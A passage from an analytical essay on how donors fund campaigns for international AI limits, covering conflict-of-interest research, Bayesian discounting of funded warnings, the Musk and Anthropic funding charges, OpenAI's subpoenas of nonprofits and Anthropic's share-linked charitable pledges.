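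Donors who can withdraw their money are also useful. A good grantmaker reads the reports, compares one group with another, notices when a campaign exaggerates, and stops funding work that achieves nothing. A campaign's other audiences rarely have time for this. But the power to withdraw money allows funders to interfere as well as supervise, and it can be hard even for the funder to tell which they are doing. For example, a funder who fears that PauseAI might polarise the debate is judging whether the money would work, but is also expressing a political opinion about who should take part in decisions on AI.

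Many campaigners would prefer to depend on members, who seem to offer both independence and accountability. If a thousand members contribute equally, H is 0.001, and no single member has enough leverage to threaten the campaign. If the leaders go wrong, members stop paying. But it is hard to recruit enough members. At $50 a year each, PauseAI would need 6,000 to cover its survival budget and about 30,000 to replace the funding SFF recommended in 2026. Its French branch has paying members, but only somewhat more than a hundred.

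Members who fund a campaign also influence it, though collectively rather than individually. People mostly join a campaign against a danger because they are frightened, and many let their membership lapse when the danger seems to recede or someone else seems to be dealing with it. Staff soon learn that an email saying a new model is more dangerous than the last will raise more money than one reporting that a safety test went well. A member-funded group therefore has to keep its members alarmed or find new ones who are. It will also find it hard to compromise. If governments offered a treaty with common risk thresholds and inspections but no ban, a group whose members had joined to stop superintelligence might have to denounce the treaty, even if its own experts thought it was the best agreement available.

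The alarm may still be justified. If the danger is as great as these campaigns believe, a group that keeps its members alarmed is keeping them informed, and members who catch it exaggerating can leave. But a member-funded group earns nothing by reporting good news, so its warnings are weaker evidence to an outsider than they would be if it sometimes had a reason to reassure people.

An endowment gives an organization's directors more freedom to change their position. FLI's directors could announce that the risk had fallen and still pay every salary, whereas a group that depends on monthly gifts might have to dismiss staff within months of saying the same. FLI's directors would still be reluctant to say it, because they have argued the opposite for more than a decade and staked much of their reputations on it. But they wouldn't need anyone's permission to do so, or to double the advertising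 budget for a campaign that most of their original donors would have opposed.

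## What a funding tie shows about a claim, and how audiences react to it

A critic who shows that one donor could close a campaign has not yet given anyone a reason to doubt what the campaign says about AI. That takes a further argument, leading from the money to the message:

1. A funder pays for the campaign.
2. The funder gains if the campaign succeeds.
3. So the campaign's message reflects the funder's interest.
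4. So audiences should discount the message.

Some critics go further and conclude that the message is false. Each step needs its own evidence, because the first two do not imply the others. For example, a seat-belt maker that donates to a road-safety charity would profit from a seat-belt law, but the charity may have wanted the law long before the donation.

### The evidence each step needs

The payment is the easiest thing to document. A critic needs to know its amount, date and purpose, and its share of the campaign's income. A gift as small as Austria's to Stop Killer Robots is no sign of influence. The date matters because a grant seldom explains a demand the campaign was already making, although the hope of getting a grant might.

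The funder's gain is harder to establish than it looks. If "gain" only means that the funder gets the outcome it wanted, step 2 is true of everyone who gives to charity and is no ground for suspicion. A better test is whether the funder would profit from the campaign's success even if the danger were imaginary. A donor who gives only because she fears superintelligence would not, since she would have spent her money preventing something that was never going to happen. The owner of a firm that sells safety inspections to AI companies would profit whether or not the danger was real. The critic also has to consider all of the funder's interests together, because a rule that helps one investment may hurt another.

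Step 3 is the causal claim that the campaign would have said something else if someone else had paid. A critic could support it with a demand that changed after a grant arrived, or with an email like the one in which New America's chief executive worried about losing money from Google. A comparison with similar groups that never took the funder's money would also help. Evidence against the claim also counts, such as FLI's decision to keep campaigning after Buterin objected. If the funder merely chose a campaign that already agreed with it, the claim is false, because the campaign would have said the same with anyone's money.

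Step 4 holds only when the audience relies on the campaign's word. Legislators often have to, because they cannot test an AI model themselves. When the campaign gives them reasons they can check, they can judge those reasons without knowing who funded the campaign.

### Taking someone's word and checking an argument

Philosophers call such reasoning *ad hominem*, an argument that answers a claim by pointing to something about the person making it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes a "circumstantial" version, which alleges that someone's position rests on self-interest rather than good evidence. In its example, industrialists produce studies showing that their factories' pollution is within the law. People may reject the studies as self-serving, but the studies may be sound.

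The philosopher Douglas Walton, who studied everyday argument, thought many attacks of this kind are reasonable. For example, a lawyer may properly question a witness's honesty, because the court has to take the witness's word. *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (Walton, 2010) lists questions for testing such an attack, and two of them fit funding charges well. The first is whether the speaker's argument depends on his credibility. The second is whether the critic concludes only that this credibility is open to question, or that what the speaker says is false.

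Walton gives the example of a parent who smokes and tells her child not to. The child may reasonably doubt her sincerity. But if he decides that her argument against smoking is worthless, he commits a fallacy, because pictures of diseased lungs are equally good evidence when a smoker shows them.

The smoking parent is inconsistent, which is different from being self-interested, and Walton's *Ad Hominem Arguments* treats bias as a separate type. The two charges can conflict. Suppose a shareholder in an AI company funds a campaign to restrict such companies. A critic might call him a hypocrite because the restrictions would lower the value of his shares, or self-interested because they would keep out competitors and raise it. The critic cannot consistently make both charges about the same restrictions and the same shares.

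*Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* makes much the same distinction as Walton. Someone who doubts a statement that rests on a person's word is replying to a statement and has not dodged an argument. Woods, in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*, also sees no logical mistake in questioning an opponent's good faith, provided the doubt is provisional and the opponent can still answer it.

It is worse for a critic to declare that nobody whose employer ever took a certain donor's money can be believed about AI, because this dismisses any reply from such a person in advance. Walton's *Poisoning the Well* (2006) analyses this as a tactic for silencing an opponent who has a right to put forward arguments. Yap's *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* argues that biases can make such an attack seem effective even to people who see that it is irrelevant.

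Campaigns for limits on AI offer both testimony and arguments. FLI's Statement on Superintelligence persuades mainly through the people who signed it, so challenging the signatories' credibility is a relevant reply. FLI's income bears on that credibility only if the money reached or influenced them. When a campaigner argues that a ban would fail without inspections, readers can look for flaws in the argument themselves. A mathematical proof is the extreme case, since who paid the mathematician makes no difference if each step follows from the last.

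A dataset is almost as secure. Anyone with an opinion poll's responses can recalculate the percentages, and anyone with the questionnaire can check it for loaded wording. Readers still have to trust the pollsters on a few things, such as whether they interviewed those people and whether they left an unwelcome poll unpublished. The funder's identity is relevant to those points, but not to whether the percentages are correct.

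### How much to discount a warning

An invented example shows how far a funding tie should weaken testimony. Suppose that a reader thinks a certain AI system is as likely to be dangerous as not, so that her probability of danger is 0.5. An honest expert examines the system. Such experts are good but fallible, and they warn with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. If the expert warns, the reader's probability should rise to:

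0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80

The starting probabilities cancel out because they are equal.

Now suppose the reader learns that the expert belongs to a group of speakers of whom 60 per cent would warn whatever they found. The other 40 per cent are honest. The probability of hearing a warning becomes:

- if the danger is real, 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92
- if it is not, 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68

After a warning, her probability of danger is therefore:

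0.92 / (0.92 + 0.68) = 0.575

The warning now moves her from 0.5 to about 0.58, a quarter of the distance it would have moved her from an honest expert. If *c* is the share of speakers who would warn regardless, the general result is:

P = (0.8 + 0.2c) / (1 + c)

This gives 0.70 when *c* is 20 per cent and 0.53 when it is 80 per cent. When every speaker would warn regardless, it gives 0.50, which is where the reader began. It never falls below that, so a compromised warning can be worthless but is not evidence that the system is safe. It would be evidence of safety only if speakers were more likely to warn when there was no danger, and a funder who only wants alarm does not produce that pattern.

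The discount applies only to warnings. If a speaker from the same group examines the system and does not warn, he must be one of the honest 40 per cent. The reader should therefore trust his result as she would any honest expert's, and her probability of danger falls to 0.20. When someone whose donors want alarm says that a system is safe, his funding does not make the statement less credible.

If a speaker would warn of danger whatever the facts were, his warning is equally weak evidence whether he gives it for a salary, to keep frightened members paying, or without pay because he made up his mind twenty years ago. The same is true of reassurances from an AI company's employee who would give them whatever the tests showed.

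*c* is the hardest part to estimate, and it does not appear in a campaign's accounts. An organisation with a single donor may have a *c* of zero if the donor never interferes and the staff follow the evidence. The speakers' past statements are a better guide, especially whether they have ever withdrawn a warning or called a system safe.

Several warnings from one circle of grantees are harder to weigh than one. If three honest experts examined the system separately and all warned, the reader's probability would rise to 0.98. If each of the three had a separate 60 per cent chance of warning whatever they found, it would rise to 0.71. But if the three share a funder, with a 60 per cent chance that all would warn whatever they found and a 40 per cent chance that all are honest, their warnings raise it only to 0.57, slightly less than one of those warnings would alone. The reader would expect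 three bought speakers to agree, so their agreement makes her more suspicious of all of them.

Selection can mislead a reader even if everyone is honest. Suppose ten honest experts examine the system, and five warn of danger while five do not. Their findings cancel out, so the probability of danger should stay at 0.5. But if a donor pays to publicise only the five warnings, and the reader does not know about the other experts, she will multiply the odds by four for each warning and end up more than 99.9 per cent sure of danger. Asking who else examined the system would be much more useful to her than asking whether the five are sincere.

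### Who takes part, and how fair people expect the work to be

Real audiences react to who is involved in a study, though they do not calculate like this. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) described an imaginary study of the health effects of trans fats to American adults recruited online. Each person read that one or more of four partners would carry it out. The partners were the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, the government's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a non-governmental organisation. People then rated on a seven-point scale how fairly they expected the partners to behave, for example whether the partners would hide unwelcome findings.

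Among 526 people, including Kellogg's lowered the fairness rating by 0.92 points, while including the Union of Concerned Scientists raised it by 0.41. Including the university or the government agency made no clear difference. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 627 people and a study of genetically modified grain, including the company lowered the rating by 0.73 and including the NGO raised it by 0.27. People who gave higher fairness ratings also tended to be more willing to use the results, such as by changing their diet or wanting the government to pay attention.

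In the trans-fat experiment, adding all three of the other partners raised Kellogg's score from 3.64 to 4.56, still well below the 5.42 the NGO scored alone. When Besley and colleagues asked another 222 people to comment in their own words, 77 per cent of those who had read about a partnership with Kellogg's said something negative, against 28 per cent of the rest, and one person was reminded of the tobacco industry.

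These people were judging a company that would help run a study of its own kind of product. A campaign's donor is usually less involved in the work, and the donor's interest may be much harder to guess. Anyone can see why a food company might want trans fats to look harmless, but few people could say what the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation would gain from a treaty on autonomous weapons. A gift from a famous AI company would be more like the situation in the experiment, and would probably reduce trust in a campaign more than a grant of the same size from an obscure foundation. The NGO's positive effect suggests that campaigns start with some goodwill, which they could lose.

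Safeguards reversed little of the loss in two later experiments on trans fats, with 1,263 and 1,076 people. *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence* tested three safeguards: a rule keeping the partners at arm's length from the university researchers, an independent advisory board, and a promise to publish all data. In the first experiment, the company's presence lowered ratings by 0.96 to 1.27 points, depending on the other partners. The arm's-length rule restored 0.42 points and the board 0.28. The promise to publish all data restored 0.17, which could be due to chance.

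In the second experiment, two or three safeguards worked no better than one. The best-rated combination with the company scored 5.20, lower than the 5.51 for the worst-rated combination without it. But participants read only short descriptions of the safeguards and had no stake in the study. A minister's adviser who spends an afternoon on a campaign's accounts may give more weight to a good safeguard than they did, though someone who sees only a headline about the donor probably won't.

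### Advice from people who declare an interest

Ratings of fairness do not show whether people act on their distrust. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. "Estimators" guessed the value of each jar after seeing it briefly from about a metre away, and earned more for accuracy. "Advisers" examined the jar closely and sent them a suggested figure. Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate, and others if the estimator guessed too high. Only some of the estimators whose advisers gained from high guesses got a prominent note about how the adviser was paid.

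Cain gives the full results in his doctoral dissertation. The experiment had 147 students as subjects, and the jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average, in dollars | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | 16.48 | 20.16 | 24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | 14.21 | 16.81 | 18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | 5.25 | 5.14 | 6.69 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. The researchers suggest that advisers felt free to exaggerate once they had given a warning, an effect they call moral licensing, and that some exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount their figures. Estimators who knew of the conflict did discount the advice more, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and the larger discount may have been due to chance.

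With disclosure, the average guess in the table was almost exactly right because students tended to undervalue the jars, and inflated advice happened to push the average towards the truth. Individual guesses, however, were further off. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people worked with house prices and had better information. The advisers' average suggestion rose from about $204,000 without a conflict to $236,000 with a hidden one and $255,000 with a disclosed one. This time, estimators who were told about the conflict discounted the advice significantly, but they still earned less than when it was hidden.

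The original paper, as quoted in Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?*, warns against treating this as a general result. It applies only loosely to campaigns, because the advisers were anonymous students who earned more for each dollar of overestimation. A campaigner who exaggerates to a legislator can lose that legislator's trust for years, and rivals are eager to point out the error. The licensing effect is still a concern, since staff who have published every donor's name may feel they have done their duty and can speak more freely.

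Disclosing a conflict of interest can make people more likely to follow advice even though they trust it less. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reviews an experiment in which people chose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Some advisers would get a prize only if the chooser took the worse lottery. When these advisers recommended it, 52 per cent of choosers followed the advice if they did not know about the prize, and 81 per cent did if the adviser had told them. Choosers who knew trusted the advice less but felt uncomfortable rejecting it, because doing so would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The effect was smaller when they learned of the conflict from someone else or could choose in private.

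When a group such as ControlAI briefs lawmakers in person, a polite lawmaker might find it awkward to doubt a campaigner who has just explained who pays his salary. But she rarely has to decide while he is in the room, and politicians are used to disappointing visitors. Reading about the campaign's funders in a newspaper would put her under less pressure than hearing about them from the campaigner.

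Numbers are especially hard to discount. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer. For example, the suggested US population was 422 million or 141 million, when the true figure was 281 million. Some students read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high or low answer. The suggestions strongly shifted the students' answers up or down, and the warnings made no significant difference. If a campaign tells a minister that the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, the figure may influence her own estimate even after she learns to distrust the campaign.

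A second opinion helps more than disclosure alone. *Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) repeated and extended the coin-jar experiment and found that disclosure improved people's decisions when they could also consult an unbiased adviser. Disclosure could hurt their decisions when the adviser with a conflict of interest gave good advice, because they discounted a sound figure. Loewenstein and colleagues add that a second opinion worked properly only if people received both pieces of advice together, knew which was which, and could see that the conflicted one was biased. Legislators working on AI seldom get an unbiased second opinion, because they hear from donor-funded campaigns and from companies with a commercial interest in the outcome.

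Researchers still disagree about how well disclosure works. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that the experiments with encouraging results often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. The problem is usually harder in the dispute over AI, because a speaker with a conflict of interest may believe what they say.

### Advertisements, campaign websites and costly acts

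Political advertising is closer to campaigning than coin jars are. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed people an attack advertisement from an unknown group and varied the information they gave about the interests behind it. Viewers who saw this information supported the attacked candidate more. Reuters' *A neat trick that makes political ads more effective* describes a 2015 study which found that attacks by unknown groups worked better than attacks by candidates, and that naming the groups' donors removed the advantage. Groups with small donors fared no better after disclosure than groups with large ones, which is discouraging for a campaign that hopes to win trust by relying on members' gifts.

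However, disclosure has to be informative to affect viewers. In randomised experiments on American rules for political advertisements, Lesenyie found that in most cases a notice naming only a group that hid its backers had no more effect than no notice. By that standard, Stop Killer Robots tells its audience little when it names the foundation that passes on its donors' money.

All of these experiments concern American elections, where viewers often know nothing else about the group and have to choose between two candidates. An official who has worked with a campaign for ten years can judge it on far more than a disclaimer, so a donor's name should change her opinion less.

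An experiment on AI campaigns could borrow a design from research on astroturf campaigns, which a hidden sponsor disguises as popular movements. Charles Cho and colleagues made up astroturf and grassroots websites about global warming and tested how more than 200 undergraduates responded, according to DeSmog's *The Science of Astroturfing*. Researchers could show everyone the same page calling for a ban on superintelligence and vary only the funding line, to name several thousand members, one billionaire, an AI company or nobody. They would need to measure both agreement with the ban and trust in the page, because the lottery experiment shows that people can trust advice less and still follow it more.

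Campaigns can also try to change what audiences think of them. *Beyond virtue* (2012), the opening chapter of a book on the credibility of international NGOs, describes how Western governments began to suspect after September 2001 that Islamic Relief was channelling money to terrorists. The charity reformed its institutions to show that it worked as similar NGOs did. A later chapter, *Credibility and compromises*, adds the case of Rugmark, a campaign against child labour in carpet-making. Its main work was hard for outsiders to observe, so it built schools, which anyone could see. These are case histories, so they are better evidence of what NGOs try than of how much trust this gains them.

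Acts that go against a speaker's interests are informative when a hired speaker would be unlikely to perform them. PauseAI's chief executive signed the statement against Anthropic although his organisation's new grants came from two early investors in the company. A reader who had put *c* at 60 per cent for speakers like him might reasonably lower it, but not to zero, because defying a donor shows only that he does not warn for the donor's sake. He might still warn regardless of the evidence, out of conviction or because his volunteers expect it.

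## The charge that campaign money serves a business interest

International limits on AI would cost some companies a lot of money and might enrich others, so critics have looked for an AI company behind the campaigns. They have pointed to Elon Musk, who gave money to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and later founded a rival to OpenAI, and to Anthropic, whose early investors include some of the largest donors to work on AI risk.

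### Musk and the pause letter

Musk signed FLI's pause letter in March 2023, the same month he registered his own AI company, xAI. Press reports on the letter noted that he had funded FLI, and critics concluded that the letter served his business interests.

The charge could be true even if Musk did not dictate the text. FLI asked laboratories to pause training for six months, but only on systems more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI could not have trained a more powerful model during that time, while a company with no model yet could have hired researchers, bought chips and trained anything up to GPT-4's level. Musk would have gained from such a pause even if more powerful systems were harmless, so he had a stake that justifies suspicion.

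The payments fit the charge much less well. Musk's one well-documented gift is the $10 million of 2015, which he gave for research eight years before the letter. FLI's tax returns also limit how much else he can have given. FLI recorded $13.3 million in contributions from 2015 to 2020 and $670.5 million in 2021, of which Vitalik Buterin's tokens made up $665.8 million. If every other dollar in those seven years had come from Musk, he would have given:

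$13.3 million + ($670.5 million − $665.8 million) = $18.0 million

That is 2.6 per cent of the total. Some of the $10 million may never have passed through FLI's accounts, but adding all of it would raise the maximum share to only about 4 per cent.

Musk's money mattered far more to FLI before Buterin's gift. If his whole $10 million passed through the accounts by 2020, it made up three-quarters of everything FLI had raised. Calling him FLI's main funder was therefore probably right in 2020 but badly out of date by 2023, when the FLI group had Buterin's money in reserve and little reason to seek more from Musk.

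The Future of Life Institute replies that Musk provided seed funding shortly after its founding and has no influence on its positions. It lists his company SpaceXAI among those whose donations it refuses. This is a good answer to the suspicion that he pays for FLI's campaigns now. FLI could also dispel suspicion about his earlier funding by publishing how much he gave each year, but its finances page has no figure for him.

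Musk went on to train large models at xAI, which casts doubt on his reasons for signing but not on those of the other 30,000 people who signed.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify, to look for links between Musk and its critics. Musk was suing to stop the company from restructuring as a for-profit business. At least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI but were not part of the case received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

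*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* names six nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed: FLI, Encode, Ekō, the San Francisco Foundation, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, also received a subpoena. OpenAI thus subpoenaed both the organiser of the Statement on Superintelligence and the group behind its parallel petition.

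In many of the subpoenas, OpenAI asked whether Musk funded the recipient or was involved with it. OpenAI also wanted documents about Meta, Gizmodo reported. It demanded all of the Midas Project's communications with journalists and lawmakers, among others, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Recipients said it had also sought their private messages about SB 53, a California bill on AI safety.

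Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was preserving evidence for the Musk case. He said Encode had taken Musk's side early on, and OpenAI wanted to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He added that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and that sending a sheriff to deliver a subpoena was normal procedure. In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, accused the groups of dodging the question of "who is really funding them".

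The groups called the subpoenas far too broad and saw them as intimidation. Encode and CANI denied any ties to Musk or Meta. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said the documents OpenAI wanted from him did not exist and the company seemed unable to believe its critics simply cared about the issue.

The Decoder described the suspected connection to Musk as unsubstantiated, and no payment from him for criticism of OpenAI appears to have come to light since. In April 2026 Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). The request concerned Musk's own efforts to block OpenAI's restructuring and take control of the company.

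Unlike Encode, FLI did once take Musk's money, and it says so on its website. FLI also recommended a $250,000 grant to Encode in 2025, which a critic could cite as an indirect link between Musk and Encode. But Musk had given his $10 million for research a decade earlier, and FLI was relying on Buterin's gift by the time of the grant.

O'Leary's question was fair, and a list of donors and amounts would have answered most of it. Letters to legislators could in principle show that Musk was coordinating the groups without paying them, but OpenAI had a separate reason to want its opponents' letters, because they discussed a bill that would regulate it. OpenAI also stood to gain if judges and lawmakers believed its critics were acting for Musk, whether or not they were.

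### "Backed by Anthropic"

By 2026 critics had moved on to Anthropic. Crozier's Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026) reported that allies of the company were backing organisations that warn about AI's harms. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative American advocacy group, called effective altruist groups "Backed by Anthropic" when it announced a report on the movement. The report itself, *The $43 Billion Machine*, places Dustin Moskovitz at the centre of the network and counts FLI and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) among its "front groups".

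These critics treat money from Anthropic and money from its shareholders as the same. Anthropic's managers control the company's money and presumably spend it in the company's interest. A shareholder who sells shares and gives away the proceeds needs no permission from Anthropic. They may want the company to prosper, but they may also have come to think it is dangerous.

According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that advocates AI safeguards. But that group runs none of the campaigns for international prohibitions. FLI explicitly refuses donations from Anthropic, and no AI company is among the known funders of CeSIA or PauseAI. ControlAI and Stop Killer Robots have donors whose names are not public, so outsiders cannot rule out an AI company among them, though they have no evidence of one.

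The word "allies" covers a much longer chain of connections. One example is the Tarbell Center, which pays journalists to work in newsrooms. When NBC published a fellow's work, it disclosed that FLI partly funds the centre, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Jaan Tallinn, who sits on FLI's board, owns shares in Anthropic. These links are real, but FLI's contribution to that journalist's salary came from Buterin's cryptocurrency, not from Anthropic's profits. The centre also says that neither it nor its donors control what fellows write.

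The largest sums cited in the charge are pledges. The New York Post, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, cited the Bull Moose report's figure of $37.8 billion that donors had "publicly pledged". The group attributes about $40 billion in pledges to Anthropic's founders and describes them as money for manipulating public opinion. The founders have not chosen recipients and can change their minds.

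### What the donors own

Tallinn's investments in AI companies are the critics' best evidence. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* notes that he invested early in DeepMind, now part of Google, and in Anthropic. Fortune (2020) found in British filings that his investment company held just under 9 per cent of Faculty, an AI firm that worked for the British government.

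Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, approached Tallinn in early 2021 while looking for the company's first investors. The investment has since made Tallinn a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). The size of his stake is unclear, but 0.1% of Anthropic would be worth about $1.5 billion at its stock-market listing price.

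Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the gains on AI safety. He argues that Anthropic's founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere, that he can give more when he is richer, and that the world most needs his giving if AI advances quickly. He has also accepted that it is fair for critics to ask why he invests in something he fears. Even if his reasoning is sound, he still has a conflict of interest as a director of FLI.

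Jaan Tallinn's past grants depended more on cryptocurrency than on Anthropic. In 2020 he pledged to give each year at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of Ether, Ethereum's currency. That minimum was $42 million for 2024, and *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* reported grants of $51 million. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, which he has said limited his giving. Much of the money he has given to campaigners so far may therefore have had nothing to do with Anthropic's success.

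Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the main donors to Coefficient Giving, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally, as their spokesperson told the New York Times. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that they have not disclosed which nonprofit. After the transfer, they can no longer get richer by helping Anthropic. But if the nonprofit still holds the shares, the amount it can give away rises and falls with Anthropic's share price, and its directors have the conflict of interest that the couple gave up. Outsiders cannot check how the directors handle that conflict without knowing who they are.

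Coefficient Giving has also had personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation when it was called Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on Anthropic's board, then resigned because the seat conflicted with Open Philanthropy's policy work. Critics have good grounds for calling Coefficient Giving an ally of Anthropic, but weaker grounds for saying the same of campaigns for a ban, which Coefficient Giving has not visibly funded.

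Some funders outside effective altruism also own shares in AI companies. The Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, announced in 2024 that it had bought Anthropic stock. The Guardian later published a series with the network's support and at first did not mention the shares, according to *The Guardian's funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar* (2026), published by the conservative site BizPac Review. The newspaper then added a notice about the shares but did not give the size of the holding.

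### What the stock-market listing changes

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Before then, most of its staff and early investors were rich mainly on paper. The table shows the charitable commitments that depend on the share price, in billions of dollars, valued at the 23 November closing price of $87.64. The figures come from Canelakes and are converted to that price. Some of them are TechCrunch's estimates.

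| | Who decides | Value | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | The company | 74 | No timetable |
| Shares pledged by employees | Employees | 21 | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those shares | The company, under a formula | 49 | Depends on the plan's terms |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | The seven founders | 118 | Mostly by November 2027, if they keep the pledge |

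Anthropic matches the shares its employees pledge, giving three for each share pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each share pledged by newer staff. An outsider who later finds this money in a campaign's accounts will struggle to tell whether it came from the company or an employee.

The pledged sums are also uncertain. Anthropic describes the founders' pledges in its filing as voluntary and revocable. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued them at the last private price. Less than a month later, the listing raised the figure to $112 billion. A fall in the share price could reverse that increase just as quickly.

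Even a small share of this money would transform the campaigns' finances. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $63.6 million in its whole 2026 round, which is 0.3 per cent of what Anthropic's employees have pledged. About half of the company's 5,300 staff take part in the giving programme, so the average participant has pledged roughly $8 million, enough to cover PauseAI's survival budget for more than 25 years. Individual pledges must vary enormously between the earliest employees and the newest.

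Few Anthropic employees are likely to spend their fortunes on stopping the work that made them rich. Some may, since people join the company because they worry about AI, but a group that tests models or drafts safety standards will probably appeal to more of them than a group that wants to close the company. By giving to what they believe in, these donors could shift the balance of the field towards milder rules even if no campaign changed its position. They may also give through donor-advised funds, where the public would not see their names. FLI states on its website that it refuses money from AI companies, but the statement does not mention their employees.

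Most holders of Anthropic shares are restricted from selling for up to 180 days after the listing, and the founders for up to a year. SFF had already settled its 2026 recommendations, including the one for PauseAI, when trading began. The critics' claim that money from Anthropic shares finances the campaigns may therefore be more accurate for 2027 than for 2026.

### Who gains from a threshold and who gains from a ban

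Suppose a new law requires every AI developer to run safety tests that cost $20 million a year. A leading company that already runs them pays nothing extra, while a start-up with $40 million in revenue has to spend half of it and may give up. The law may still be good, but the leader benefits whether or not the tests make anyone safer. Lawmakers can reduce this effect by exempting small developers, but the rule then mainly burdens companies just behind the leaders.

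Doescher (2026) applies this reasoning to Anthropic in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*. She argues that the company needs to keep its place in an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue continues to accelerate.

A ban on superintelligence would work differently, because it would stop the leaders from selling what their investors are paying for. Let *M* be the yearly profit of all advanced AI companies together and *s* the leader's share of it. A rule that changes these to *M′* and *s′* benefits the leader only if:

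s′M′ > sM

Suppose the industry's profit is $100 billion and the leader's share is 30 per cent, or $30 billion. A threshold that drives out weaker rivals might raise that share to 40 per cent without changing the industry's profit, so the leader earns $40 billion. A ban might protect the leader from newcomers and raise its share by the same amount, but if it also halves the industry's profit, the leader earns $20 billion. With these shares, the leader gains from a ban only if the industry keeps more than three-quarters of its profit.

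Much therefore depends on what companies could still sell under a ban. The moratorium Tallinn favours would let them keep selling their current models, which would preserve today's revenue, save them the cost of training new systems, and keep out competitors that had not yet caught up. A company valued only on its present sales might welcome it. But investors who value Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion presumably expect it to grow with each new generation of models, so a halt would most likely cost them a great deal.

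Critics could quote CeSIA in support of this reasoning. CeSIA told donors that common thresholds would be "protection, not constraint" for responsible laboratories, which lose out when rivals can ignore safety, and that clear rules would reduce uncertainty for companies. It was trying to show that companies might accept its proposal, which is not improper, but it was also acknowledging that some of the companies it wants to regulate would benefit.

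Which companies benefit from a limit depends on where the threshold is set. In CeSIA's example of AI speeding up AI research, a common rule at Anthropic's twofold threshold would have forced OpenAI to tighten its own rule and left Anthropic's unchanged. A year later, the same rule might have constrained Anthropic first. In November 2026, FLI cited a report by the testing group METR as evidence that AI had nearly doubled the speed of development at Anthropic. The leading company usually reaches a threshold first, so a rule that protects a company one year can constrain it the next.

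The choice of what an AI limit measures matters as much as the level at which it is set. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who signed the Global Call, proposed industry-wide limits based partly on how well a model predicts text before its later training. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that such a limit, used alone, would miss the abilities that models gain in later training and push companies to do more of that training, which he considers riskier. Dina (2026) reports this exchange in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*. Both men may be right about the engineering, but each works for a company that would rather the limits burdened its competitors.

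Another possible measure is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An Anthropic co-founder said that most of the company's 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A limit at that level would not affect most of its current models, but it would sound strict to anyone who did not know this.

The charges against Musk and Anthropic concern rules with opposite effects. The 2023 pause would have helped a company that was behind, while thresholds can help companies that are ahead. A critic who says only that "regulation" serves a funder hasn't specified which rule, or whether it would increase or reduce the funder's wealth.

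### Campaigning against one's own shares

Tallinn's public statements run against his interest as an investor in Anthropic. In early December 2026 he told the BBC that the process of AI helping to build more AI "needs to stop", and that he expected human extinction within a few years if people lost control of it. According to Dina, he also saw it as a step in the right direction when the Trump administration stopped the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

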